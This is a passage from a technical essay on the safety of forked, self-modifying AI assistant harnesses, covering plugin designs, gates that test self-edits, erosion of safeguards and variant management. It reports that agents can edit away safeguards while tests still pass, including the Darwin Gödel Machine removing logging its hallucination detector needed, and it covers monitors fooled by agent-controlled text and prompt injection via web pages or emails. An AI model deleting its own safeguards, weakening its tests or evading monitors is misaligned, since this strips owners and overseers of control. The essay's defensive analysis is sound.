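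The restrictions made the agent much less capable. On 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each, L3M solved 41.7% when the agent had a shell (a way to run arbitrary commands) and nobody reviewed its use. It solved 27.0% without the shell, when the agent could undo every action or a token limited its reach in advance. Being able to write its own tools accounted for only about 3 points of that 27.0%. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%. Some of Claude Code's lead probably reflects tuning, since L3M trailed it even with a shell and L3M's developers hadn't optimised their system. But the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% occurred within the same harness, and an owner who noticed such a drop would be tempted to turn the shell back on.

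### DeepSeek Harness and removable parts

The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in making the harness variable. It released DeepSeek Harness as a developer preview in August 2026. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) describes a micro-kernel design, in which plugins add functions to a very small core, and a log of events that the harness can add to but not rewrite. 王 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己*, an essay arguing that DeepSeek's real bet is on AI modifying itself, lists the model, memory, sandbox, user interface and even the agent's main loop as replaceable. An optional feature lets the agent inspect the running harness and load plugins into it.

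The harness trusts its plugins and can run them in its own process. A plugin could therefore interfere with a permission check running beside it, so the small core isn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. An owner who wanted one would have to put it outside the process, for instance in a gateway like NanoClaw's. DeepSeek's design instead offers a way to remove a change cleanly.

Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026) present the theory behind this in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* and implemented it in a framework called Cordis. They expect future agents to modify their own components while serving requests. If each modification required a restart, the agent would lose its work in progress each time, and a faulty modification could disable the process needed to repair it.

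In Cordis, every change a plugin makes comes with an inverse. If a change takes the state from γ to δ, the plugin supplies a function *g* with *g*(δ) = γ, and the framework stores it. Suppose a mail plugin registers a command and then subscribes to incoming messages. To remove the plugin, the framework cancels the subscription and then deletes the command. Shi and colleagues prove that undoing changes in reverse order recovers each earlier state exactly. Each inverse receives the state its change produced and returns the state before that change, which is the input for the next inverse.

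Extending this to many plugins at once takes more assumptions. All changes must go through the framework, and different plugins' changes must not interfere with one another. 王 adds that plugins must not depend on each other in a circle, and that each must eventually finish. Most importantly, every inverse must work. The plugin's author supplies the inverse, and in a self-modifying agent that author may be the agent itself.

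王 relates a critic's objection that a plugin might write straight to a database, trigger a payment or send an email. No function *g* can undo a sent email, because the recipient already has it. Sending an apology creates a third state rather than restoring the first. L3M has the same limit, since rewinding an agent restores its files but can't recall anything that has left the machine. Holding messages back, as *Kairos* proposes, helps a little. Deleting a message is a true inverse while it waits in the outbox, so an enforced ten-minute delay would make sending reversible for ten minutes.

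Even a perfect removal of a plugin restores only the software. 王 cites an experiment that combined tools, planning, memory, self-reflection and retrieval. On one question-answering test, an agent with tools alone beat the agent that had all five. Plugins can coexist without technical conflict and still make the model behave worse, and the Cordis theorems don't cover that.

### Where a fixed core runs out

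The household might also want the assistant never to send anything that would embarrass a family member, which no fixed rule can recognise. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, applies fixed rules where it has them and refers every other request to a language model, which judges whether the request is necessary for the task and safe. The monitor still blocks refused requests before they take effect, but the decision is less reliable because a model can be wrong and, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, a model acting as monitor still reads text that the agent controls. For requests that reach the model, the monitor therefore has an error rate instead of a guarantee, and that rate may differ between forks that produce different kinds of text.

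Designers can sometimes restrict the form of a message instead of judging its meaning. L3M supports a pattern in which a separate agent with no permissions reads an untrusted web page and answers a question about it with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if the page takes over that agent completely, the agent with real permissions sees only one of the three words, which limits the page's influence to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per question. The page therefore can't dictate an email, but the answer may still be false, and few household tasks consist of multiple-choice questions.

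Some owners will also need to change the core. An owner who wants the assistant to make phone calls may find that the core doesn't represent calls, so no rule can require approval for one. They can wait for the upstream project to add calls, bypass the core, or edit it in their own fork. The proof won't cover the edited fork until someone redoes the proof. L3M offers partial protection, since a change that breaks a proved property won't build. But as Eisenach and colleagues point out, a change that rewrites the property will build, so they advise that someone other than the agent making the change should control the specification. In a household, the owner who wants the feature probably also controls the specification.

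Finally, every fork inherits the core's flaws, and the Linux kernel shows how hard a shared core can be to keep sound. In *shirudo*, a conference talk on patching running kernels, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki put the number of kernel fixes at about 33 a day. They also describe how the internet company Cloudflare responded to CopyFail, a serious kernel flaw disclosed in May 2026. Cloudflare normally updates and reboots its servers on a four-week cycle, so it used eBPF to block the flaw without waiting for a reboot. Covering all its machines still took 26 to 30 hours.

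## Testing each change before it takes effect

An owner who wants the household assistant to make phone calls may have to change code that a fixed core is supposed to protect. Supporters of gates would let any part of a harness change, including its permissions and checks, as long as each change first passes tests or a reviewing model or a person approves it. Forks that follow this rule may share no code, only the procedure for changing it, so their safety depends on how many unsafe changes that procedure catches.

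### From proofs to benchmark scores

The strictest test anyone has proposed requires a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code and a goal chosen by the user, expressed as a utility function (a score for how well things go). The program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would be useful, and makes the rewrite when it finds one. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite, so Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal.

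No part of a Gödel machine is permanently fixed. The essay *2006* (2007), on the history of AI, notes that the machine may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. The proof guarantees only that a change is worthwhile according to the machine's utility function. If a household agent's utility function rewarded answered emails but left out the owner's approval, a valid proof could justify deleting the approval rule.

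Real agents can't prove beforehand that a change to their code will help, because its value depends on how a model will respond to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses the agent in another. It replaces proof with experiment, using a program that starts with a single coding agent and builds up an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, decides on a new feature and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. Scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2%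 to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

Keeping weak versions makes sense in a laboratory, where none of them acts for real users. A deployed assistant needs a check to determine which single version runs.

### Collecting failures, editing, testing and admitting

Newer systems mostly follow the same loop. They collect failures, propose an edit, test the edited copy away from real users, accept or reject it, and keep the ability to restore the old version.

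*Self-Harness* begins by running the current harness on tasks whose results a program can check. It groups the failures by what went wrong and by what the agent did to cause it, so two timeouts with different causes end up in different groups. The same model that runs the agent then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group, and notes what each might break. Every edit gets its own copy of the harness. The copy attempts the original (held-in) tasks and also a held-out set whose transcripts the model never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of tasks passed in each set, the gate admits an edit only when

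Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit fails if the agent completes ten more tasks in one set but one fewer in the other. The system logs every decision, so people can trace how the harness reached its current form.

The accepted edits were modest. One told the agent to create the required output file early, and another interrupted it after 50 tool calls. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, success rose from 40.5% to 61.9% with the model MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% with Qwen3.5 and from 42.9% to 57.1% with GLM-5. Gains on new tasks would probably be somewhat smaller, because the gate used these same held-out tasks to choose the edits. The percentages also fit a held-out set of only 21 tasks, each attempted twice, so a single lucky success could be enough for an edit to pass. When several edits pass in one round, the published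 algorithm merges them without first checking that the combination also passes.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to OpenClaw, an assistant already in use, by rewriting its source code. MOSS scans recent conversations for poor answers, and the user can flag one by complaining in the chat. Once it has a batch of failures, it calls an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, for each of seven stages: locate the fault, plan a fix, review the plan, write the code, review the code, score the result and reach a verdict. Before scoring, it runs the new version several times on the prompts that had failed, in temporary containers without access to the live assistant or the user's data. If the verdict is good, the assistant tells the user and waits for permission to switch to the new version.

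MOSS then restarts the assistant on the new code and checks its health every five seconds for 90 seconds. If the assistant passes three checks in a row, MOSS makes the switch permanent. Otherwise, it restores the last version that worked. These checks establish that the program is running and responding, so an assistant that had begun to send mail without approval would pass them.

In the published trial of MOSS, the average score on four office tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after an edit that added 177 lines. The edit was tested only on those four tasks, which were the same ones it was meant to fix, and nobody checked whether it had broken anything else. The software also gave the user's consent automatically.

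### Checking what a change breaks

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate that checks whether a new rule makes an agent's work worse before the rule becomes permanent. Their system scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, it leaves a notice, and the agent can respond by writing itself a new rule of behaviour. With the new rule in force, the gate replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases in which something had gone well. The rule is kept only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

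Across 16 runs with four models, the gate admitted 420 rules and rejected 383 based on replay. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but broken something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would therefore have admitted 631 rules, a third of which would have broken something. Some of the 211 may be false alarms, since a model's performance varies from run to run and nobody ran a second replay to confirm the results. With only two protected cases, the gate probably also missed other damage.

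Replay also needs a resettable environment. For the command-line tasks, this would have meant rebuilding the whole environment for each rule, so the gate used a weaker check. It applied the rule for the next three sessions and checked whether the failure recurred. This check uses no protected cases, and it rejected no rules in those runs. A household assistant has much the same problem, because replaying last Tuesday's exchange with the school would require an imitation mail server. The weaker check also puts a rule into effect before anyone knows whether it works.

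An agent can predict the effects of each edit before testing it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every edit comes with a manifest listing the failure that prompted it, the supposed cause, the fix, the tasks it should repair and the tasks it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares the predictions with the results and undoes edits that didn't work, file by file. Ten rounds raised success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

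The agent predicted benefits fairly well, naming 51.4% of the tasks that its edits went on to fix, about five times as many as random guessing would have. But it named only 11.1% of the tasks that its edits broke, against 5.4% for guessing. A person who approved changes by reading the predictions in these manifests would get no warning of about eight in nine regressions. The system can still use the manifest to decide whether to undo an edit whose prediction fails, but only after the edit has run.

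### What a gate adds

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared rewriting a small harness with and without a gate, using repairs to two open-source projects as the tasks. Without the gate, a model rewrote all four of the harness's modules at once. With it, the model changed one module at a time, and each change took effect only if the harness did no worse on eight validation tasks and used fewer than 110,000 tokens per task. They then tested both harnesses on 40 other tasks.

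| | Ungated rewrite | Gated, one module at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the model used in development | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Tokens per task with that model | 451,600 | 46,700 |
| Solved after a switch to a stronger model | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The gate rejected one edit, which raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. With that edit, the agent did much better on the development tasks but worse on the validation tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit. The ungated rewrite had raised the turn limit to 28, so much of the token saving probably comes from the cost limit. A difference of three tasks in 40 could easily be chance, and the gated arm also used 100 test runs during development, compared with 24 for the ungated arm. The experiment is decent evidence that a gate can stop wasteful changes but weak evidence that it makes the agent more capable, and safety was not measured.

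A gate can also admit changes that help only on its own tests. *RRSI* measured this with a harness developed on legal tasks. Unrestricted rewriting raised the score on those tasks from 89.4 to 92.8, but it raised the average on three other office benchmarks only from 39.7 to 40.3. Two earlier methods, including that of Lin and colleagues, produced harnesses that scored below the starting one on the other benchmarks.

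RRSI restricts both the proposals and the gate. It allows fewer edits per proposal as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused an improvement. Before testing, a model reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers. The gate first measures how much an unchanged harness's score varies by chance, then rejects candidates that fall further than that below the best score so far. A more expensive harness must also show a matching gain. With these restrictions, the score on the legal tasks rose less, to 90.5, but the average elsewhere rose to 43.6. One household's test cases would come from one mailbox, so a gate built on them could easily approve an edit that works only for last month's mail.

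### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of admitted changes carry a regression undetected by the gate, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a fork has at least one such regression after *n* changes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 changes. If 10,000 forks admit ten changes each, about 1,000 of those 100,000 changes contain an undetected regression, spread over roughly 960 forks. To keep the chance for a single fork below 5% over 100 changes, no more than about one in 2,000 admitted changes could carry an undetected regression.

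Nobody has measured the real rate, and the errors are unlikely to be independent. The 63% figure assumes independence, but the expected total of 1,000 doesn't. If many forks use the same model to write and review their changes, the same mistake may turn up in hundreds of them or in none. Overseers who found one instance of a shared mistake could search for the others, but they would have to find 1,000 unrelated mistakes one by one.

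Changes also interact. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a run in which a gate rejected any edit that made the agent fail a task it had previously solved. Five similar edits in a row passed. After the sixth, performance fell by 14.0%, because side effects too small for the gate to detect had built up. Tayebati and colleagues saw a slower decline with one of their models. It started ahead of an agent without the system but fell slightly behind as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, although every rule had passed the gate.

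Safety can fail in the same way. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports 43 pairs of updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, and 18 unsafe sets of three in which no single update or pair explained the danger. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 100 changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Retesting the whole fork at intervals takes fewer tests. Tayebati and colleagues did this with their stored sessions but didn't catch the decline, which consisted of small losses spread over many tasks.

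### Losing a safeguard while the tests pass

These gates mostly measure whether the agent completes its tasks, and ordinary tasks rarely depend on a safeguard. If the owner would have approved every reply in the test set, an assistant without the approval rule does just as well as one with it, and may do better because it never has to wait for an answer. *Code as Agent Harness* makes a similar point about a new tool format that saves tokens but weakens the limits on what the agent may do. RRSI's gate marks recently used components for deletion if they have brought no measurable gain, which removes clutter but could also remove a safeguard.

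*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) mentions a real case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its hallucination detector needed. The paper's experiments concern a less obvious kind of loss. Suppose two rules each prevent the household assistant from sending unapproved mail. Tests won't detect the deletion of one rule, because the other still works, but deleting the second leaves the owner unprotected. The paper defines a harness's margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would let harm occur in more than 5% of the tasks that invite it. In this example, the first deletion lowers the margin from two to one, which tests of the present harness can't reveal.

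Researchers tested ten gates, or rules for accepting changes to a harness, in 411 runs. In most runs, they planted the changes that deleted safeguards themselves. In one environment, the agent's notes contained another user's working password, and four written safeguards were meant to stop the agent from using it. A gate that accepted any version that solved more tasks let through 48% of the deletions, and five of six harnesses ended up unprotected. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%, and all six harnesses stayed protected.

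The significance test stopped working when the safeguards got in the way of the task. In a simulated clean-up job with a tight limit on steps, an agent with all four safeguards completed 30% of ordinary tasks, and an agent with none completed all of them. The gate then accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the rule that the agent must ask the owner before deleting anything. More testing made this worse. The strength of the evidence for a change is roughly

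*z* = *g*√*n* / *σ*,

where *g* is the average gain in success, *n* is the number of test tasks and *σ* is how much the gain varies between tasks. Four times as many tasks double *z*, so the gate will now admit a deletion that brings only half the gain. In one comparison at the same cost to the agent, gates with 20 tasks kept all six harnesses protected, and gates with 40 tasks lost all six.

A lost safety margin becomes dangerous when the owner changes the model. One agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs when its harness was used with the model it had developed under, but in 57.5% with a weaker model. The harm was much smaller with strong models, and all the safeguards were instructions to the model. A check in the mail gateway's code wouldn't weaken when the owner switched to a cheaper model. But if two such checks overlapped and the agent could edit them, a test could still fail to detect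 that one had been deleted.

### What separate safety tests would need

A safety test has to give the agent a reason to break the rule. For the household assistant, the tester could set up an imitation mail server, simulate an owner who doesn't answer, and put two messages in the inbox: an urgent request from the school and a false statement that the owner has already agreed. The test would count the messages that reach the server without a matching approval. Since it examines only outgoing mail, it would work on forks with entirely different code, which few other checks can do. But it has to cover every route out of the fork, and the author of the test may not know about some of them, such as a calendar tool that sends invitations.

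A change that makes the agent less safe has to be rejected, even if it improves performance elsewhere. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a gate that runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and rejects the new one if it does worse on safety.

Running enough tests is harder. So and colleagues calculate that if a change causes new harm in 0.8% of tempting situations, a gate must run the old and new harness once each in about 200 such situations to have an 80% chance of catching the harm. For an owner who makes one change a month, that is 4,800 runs a year, which few households would pay for.

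Even then, the gate could approve a harness that was one deletion away from failure. In the password experiment, a gate that ran 120 harm tests on each version kept all six harnesses protected, but five of them were in this position. So and colleagues therefore tried removing each safeguard in turn and checking that the rest still prevented harm. This check also kept all six harnesses protected, and misuse under the weaker model was 4%, compared with 21% for the gate that tested only the complete harness. In the clean-up job, however, this check preserved safeguards that slowed the agent down, which lowered success by 35 points.

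Freezing the text of the safety rules takes fewer resources than testing each change, and it worked well in a small trial of four runs. But it requires knowing which text matters for safety. One of the four harnesses kept all its frozen rules but gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that advised against extra account checks.

The agent must not be able to change the tests, or it can pass them by weakening them. Outsiders may also plant misleading test cases. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or logs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping all safeguards outside the harness and having new code reviewed before use. *Self-Harness*, Lin and colleagues and Tayebati and colleagues all put the evaluation where the agent can't edit it. So in practice these systems also have a fixed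 core, made up of the gate and its tests. Researchers maintain this core in a research project, but in a household the owner does, and an owner who is tired of waiting for slow tests can ask a coding agent to remove them.

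## Managing all forks as one product family

A gate judges one fork at a time, so even if every fork has a good gate, nobody has an overview of how the forks differ. Researchers who study software variability (how versions of a program differ) would first create that overview by listing what may vary and in which combinations. They would then produce each fork from the list or check it against the list. They developed their methods for products such as car electronics and industrial machinery, whose makers had trouble with diverging copies long before language models could write code.

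### What copying costs

Companies often make a new version of a program by copying the existing one, editing the copy and maintaining it separately. Researchers call this *clone-and-own*, and an owner who forks a household assistant does much the same. *Seamless Variability Management With the Virtual Platform* (Mahmood, Strüber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that copies its basic calculator to make a scientific one, then copies that to make a graphing one. While building the graphing calculator, the developers notice that the basic one has since received a bug fix. They apply the fix to the graphing calculator, and only then realise that the scientific one needs it too. With more copies, developers lose track of which came from which and what each contains.

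The usual alternative is a platform, a single code base from which the company derives each version by setting options. The Linux kernel, for example, has more than 15,000 options. *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse* (Krüger and Berger, 2020) compared the two methods using 26 interviews at Axis, which makes network cameras, and 57 earlier publications. The median saving on developing a new variant was about 67% with a platform, compared with 35% in a report on cloning. Building a feature for a platform cost about 20% more, because it had to work for everyone. Much of this evidence comes from companies' own accounts of adopting a platform, and companies seldom publish their failures, so the savings are probably somewhat overstated.

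In the interviews, Axis's developers said that spreading bug fixes took more work on the platform than with clones, contrary to a common belief. One of them explained why: "For long-living clones, we don't do it at all." Cloning therefore seems to take less work partly because nobody repairs the clones. This neglect is a greater risk with a household assistant that can read its owner's mail than with a calculator.

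### Features, constraints and binding times

A *feature* is a named function that a variant can have or lack. A *feature model* lists the features, marks each as mandatory or optional, and states *constraints* on how they combine. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Product Line Scoping* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) gives a smart-home example in which every system has a camera, colour-controlled lighting is optional, and an alarm requires a motion sensor.

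A small model of the household assistant could have five features: mail reading, which is mandatory, and mail sending, approval, web browsing and a shell, which are optional. Two constraints apply:

- sending → approval (a variant that can send mail must include approval)
- ¬(browsing ∧ shell) (no variant may have both, because a hostile web page could get the agent to run commands)

Five on/off features give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Making mail reading mandatory leaves 16. The first constraint rules out one of the four combinations of sending and approval, and the second rules out one of the four combinations of browsing and shell, so 3 × 3 = 9 valid variants remain. A short script could check any proposed fork against these rules before anyone writes code, and the same rules would apply to every household.

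The check covers only what someone has put in the model. Suppose an owner adds the calendar tool that emails invitations. Adding it as a sixth feature without constraints doubles the number of valid variants to 18, and three of them can send invitations but have no approval feature. Someone has to realise that invitations are mail and add a constraint, which leaves 15. Even then, the model ensures only that the fork includes an approval feature, not that the approval code covers invitations.

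A *variation point* is a place in the code where variants differ, such as a line in the send tool that runs the approval check if the feature is on. The *binding time* is when the choice between variants becomes fixed, which may be when a programmer writes the code, when the compiler builds the program, or while the program is running. If approval is a setting that the program reads while running, an agent that can edit the settings file can switch it off. If the compiler built the check in, the agent would have to change the code and rebuild the program.

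Many choices in an agent stay open until it is running. Gertler and colleagues observe that the harness keeps reassembling the system prompt, tool definitions and list of helper agents during a run. A feature model that describes only the code will therefore miss some of the reasons forks behave differently.

### Choices fixed when a model writes the code

Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for describing a program in ordinary language and leaving all the code to a model. In *Where Did the Variability Go?*, Tërnava (2026) counted the command-line options in ten C and C++ programs made this way. These options are switches that a user can set when starting a program to change what it does. Six of the programs had none, and the other four had 45 in total. The long-established video encoder x264 has 184.

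She also counted the variables that determine which code the compiler includes. x264 uses 117 of them, in 2,201 places. The ten generated programs had 27, all of them platform checks, fallback values for mathematical constants or parts of other people's libraries, and none offered a designed choice. Tërnava concludes that the model settles every choice when it writes the code, unless the developer asks for something else. She calls this moment *generation time* and treats it as a new binding time.

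x264 is much larger than the other programs, with about 71,000 lines against 201 to 14,077. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the standard word-counting tool GNU wc has eight options in about 800 lines. Age might explain more of it. Both x264 and wc have had many years to collect requests from users, and the comparison includes no new programs by human programmers, which may also have few options. Ten programs, none of them an agent harness, are too few to establish a general rule.

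The pattern is still plausible for forks. An owner who asks a coding agent to add Telegram support will get it, probably without a switch to turn it off. This makes forks harder to review, because when one has no approval check, the reviewer can't tell from the code whether the owner decided against it or never thought to ask for it.

### Variability by Regeneration

Tërnava proposes *Variability by Regeneration*, a three-part method that leaves the options out of the code. A model writes a separate program for each variant, and people manage the choices outside the code. When people write code by hand, a configurable program takes a lot of work to build, but each further version of it takes little. With models, new code takes little work, but people already find that code hard to understand, and adding options would make it harder.

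The specification is S = ⟨F, τ, V, C⟩. F is the set of features, and τ gives each feature a type, such as on/off or a choice from a list. V is the set of variants people want, and C contains the "requires" and "excludes" constraints. Each variant *v* gives a value to every feature it includes.

The generation function turns a variant into code:

A = G(S, *v*, Π, L),

where A is the resulting program, Π is a prompt template with coding rules and L is the language model. G takes no existing code as input. The model writes the whole variant from scratch and labels each piece of code with the feature it implements.

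The dispatcher receives a user's request and starts the variant whose features match it best.

Three contracts apply to the generated code:

- A variant contains no code for the features it excludes, not even code that never runs.
- Every feature it includes has at least one labelled place in the code.
- The specification sets the binding time of each feature in each variant. The default is generation time, but a variant can ask for an option that users set at run time.

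The model can't guarantee any of this, so the method calls for checking each program against the contracts and regenerating it if it fails.

Tërnava demonstrated the method on wc, with six features and three variants. The one constraint was that reporting the longest line requires counting lines. She wrote the specification and the prompt template by hand, and Claude Opus 4 wrote a complete C program for each variant. The minimal variant always counts lines, while the standard one counts them when the user types an option. Users still type "wc", and a small script picks the program. To add the longest-line feature to the standard variant, she changed one line of the specification and regenerated only that variant.

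She acknowledges that a model's output varies from run to run and may contain subtle bugs or insecure code, and that she tried the method on only one small family and checked the contracts by hand. Two variants with the same feature may also implement it differently, so fixing one doesn't automatically fix the other. For repairs, she proposes *anchored regeneration*, in which the model receives the existing code and the change to the specification, then updates only the affected part. This requires keeping the same model, and she didn't try it on the wc programs.

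The contracts also have a gap that would matter more for an agent than for a word counter. As formally defined, the first contract forbids only code labelled with an excluded feature. If the model wrote a routine that sends mail and labelled it "calendar", or didn't label it at all, the variant could still satisfy the contract. Neither of the first two contracts' definitions mentions unlabelled code, although Tërnava argues that together they leave no code without a specified feature.

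The dispatcher would have to be part of a fixed core, because some of its choices are decisions about permissions. Choosing between two word counters is harmless, but if one assistant can send mail and another can't, a hostile email could be worded to resemble a request for the one that can.

### Rebuilding an agent's fork

For agents, this means keeping the specification permanently and treating the fork's code as replaceable. When upstream publishes a new version, a coding agent rebuilds the fork from a clean copy of that version, which already contains the latest fixes.

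Open Skill Index's *Nanoclaw migrate-nanoclaw* preserves the instructions for NanoClaw's migration command as they stood in April 2026. In outline, small models examine how the fork differs from upstream, and a coding agent describes the differences in plain text in the migration guide. Each entry gives what the owner wanted, the files involved and how to make the change. A simple change, such as having the assistant answer to "@Bob" instead of "@Andy", needs only a sentence. For something unusual, such as translating every outgoing message into Spanish through an outside service, the guide includes the code. Once the owner has confirmed the entries, the agent reinstalls the skills on the clean copy, follows the guide and runs the tests. It then replaces the old code, keeping a backup.

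A safeguard can be lost when a fork is rebuilt. The agent checks the guide's file names and code against the fork, but it checks for omissions only against its own earlier analysis. If the small models missed the three lines that enforce the approval rule, neither the guide nor the rebuilt fork will contain them. Upstream's tests will still pass, because upstream never had that rule. The owner would have to notice that the rule was missing from a list of customisations, which is harder than spotting a wrong entry.

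A clean rebuild also doesn't clear the assistant's memory. The command copies over the agent's standing instructions and leaves its data folders alone. Most owners would want this, but it means the misleading note about replies to the school would remain.

NanoClaw's newer recipe treats a fork as a list of skills and leaves less to a model. According to NanoClaw's *Skills*, many installation steps now include exact directives that an ordinary program can carry out, such as copying a file or adding a line. If the program can't apply them, a coding agent reads the accompanying text. Two forks that install the same version of the Telegram skill therefore get the same Telegram files, and one fix can serve both. But NanoClaw keeps no manifest of features in which upstream could declare that sending requires approval, so tests of the assembled fork have to catch bad combinations.

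*GEAR* (Sanwouo, Zine and colleagues, October 2026) uses a feature model to generate multi-agent systems. The model has 53 features, covering areas such as tools, memory and execution controls, and allows about 240 million valid configurations. In the paper's example, one agent parses logs and another looks for the causes of faults. If a user asks for the two agents to run both in parallel and in a loop, GEAR reports a conflict and prompts the user to choose one. It then fills in templates to produce code for any of ten agent frameworks, so the same specification and templates always give the same code.

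This reliability limits what owners can ask for. GEAR can't generate anything outside its 53 features, and Sanwouo and colleagues deliberately left out some capabilities, such as handling images. They also assessed whether 32 of the features could be implemented in each framework, and found a way for 271 of the 320 feature-framework pairs. This is evidence that translation is feasible, but it doesn't show that the resulting agents behave alike.

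GEAR omits any feature it can't translate and notes the omission in a report. That may be acceptable for a memory setting, but if the missing feature were approval, an owner who hadn't read the report would be running an assistant without a safeguard the specification required. A generator for agents with access to real accounts should refuse to build the agent if it can't translate approval.

| Method | What the owner keeps | What produces the code | Two rebuilds from the same input |
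|---|---|---|---|
| Variability by Regeneration | A formal specification | A model, from scratch | May differ anywhere |
| NanoClaw's migration command | A guide in ordinary text, with some code | A coding agent, starting from clean upstream | Same core, but customisations may differ |
| NanoClaw's recipe | A list of skills and how they fit together | Mostly exact copying | Mostly the same |
| GEAR | A formal specification | Templates | The same |

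### What owners have to write down

People who edit freely now have to record each change in a form that survives the next rebuild. Under April's migration instructions, an owner who upgrades with an outdated guide gets a warning, and if they continue, they lose every change made since the guide was written. NanoClaw's recipe likewise protects only changes owners have turned into skills.

The software enforces some of this. According to NanoClaw's upgrade instructions from October 2026, the program compares its code with a record of the last approved upgrade each time it starts. If they differ, the assistant won't start, even if the owner committed the change deliberately. Updates also overwrite messaging code that the owner has edited by hand. These measures make unrecorded edits hard to ignore, but an owner who only wanted shorter replies may be frustrated when the assistant won't start.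 The instructions include a way to update the record by hand as a last resort, and an impatient owner could use it without recording the change anywhere else.

Axis handles free editing by combining both methods. Its developers copy the platform to build something for a customer and usually merge the result back soon after release. They keep some copies separate, especially for new kinds of product, but Krüger and Berger found that merging becomes far more expensive the longer a copy stays separate. NanoClaw's advice to edit first and convert the result into a skill later follows the same pattern. However, Axis has a platform team to maintain the merged code, while a household has only a coding agent and an owner with limited patience for the work.

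Mahmood and colleagues propose a more gradual approach. Developers first record where each copy came from, then which features its code implements. They add switches, a feature model and finally a shared platform only as the number of variants grows. Software can record the origins in the background, but developers have to name the features themselves, preferably while they still remember what they wrote. Mahmood and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying typical changes to a system with four variants and 57,400 lines of code, and concluded that the records saved considerable effort.

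Managing four variants in one organisation is very different from managing thousands of private forks, but the first two steps would suit agents well. A coding agent that has just written a feature can label it with very little extra work. However, households would have to share those records for upstream to know which forks contain a particular piece of code, and a list of an assistant's features could reveal a good deal about a family's health or finances.

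### When two rebuilds differ

Suppose the specification requires approval for sending mail, and the owner rebuilds the fork twice. One version checks for approval just before a message leaves. The other checks when the message enters the queue, so a faulty retry could still send an earlier, uncorrected draft. Both versions have an approval check, label it correctly and pass a simple test, but an owner who carefully read the first would know very little about the second.

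Rebuilding can also undo repairs that nobody wrote down. Suppose the coding agent once discovered that the family's mail server sometimes reports an error after delivering a message, and added a few lines of code to prevent duplicates. If neither the specification nor a test mentions this, the rebuilt agent may send duplicates again. Owners can prevent this by recording every such lesson in the specification, but that makes it longer and harder to read. NanoClaw's migration guide already has this problem to some extent, since it has to include code for unusual changes.

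Clearer instructions reduce the variation. NanoClaw advises people who write skills to try them with a small, cheap model and rewrite any instructions it gets wrong. This is a sensible test for vagueness, though two models can misread an instruction in the same way. For a safeguard such as the approval code, it would be better for every fork to copy the code exactly and for models to write only the features around it. The generation function in Variability by Regeneration doesn't allow for this, because it takes no existing code, but NanoClaw could do it by shipping the approval check as a skill.

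## Whether security fixes reach the forks

If every fork contained an exact copy of the approval code, one patch could repair it everywhere. Fixing the rest of a fork's code takes five steps. The owner, or an agent acting for them, has to learn of a flaw, determine whether the fork has it, transfer the fix into the fork's code, check that it works, and deploy it to the running assistant.

Divergence makes every step harder. Upstream announces flaws in its own code, so an owner who has replaced the mail tool may not hear that the replacement has the same flaw. The fork's version number no longer shows which flaws it has. A patch may fail to apply because the fork has changed the lines it modifies, and upstream's tests may call functions that the fork no longer has. An owner with many customisations also has more to lose from a bad update, and so more reason to delay updating.

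### Missed fixes in ordinary forks

The best evidence on how often fixes go missing comes from software that people forked by hand. In *PaReco*, Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues examined 182 pairs of GitHub projects in which one began as a copy of the other. Both projects were still active in August 2021 but had stopped exchanging changes at least six months earlier. The researchers looked for fixes that each project should have taken from the other, giving 364 source-target pairs.

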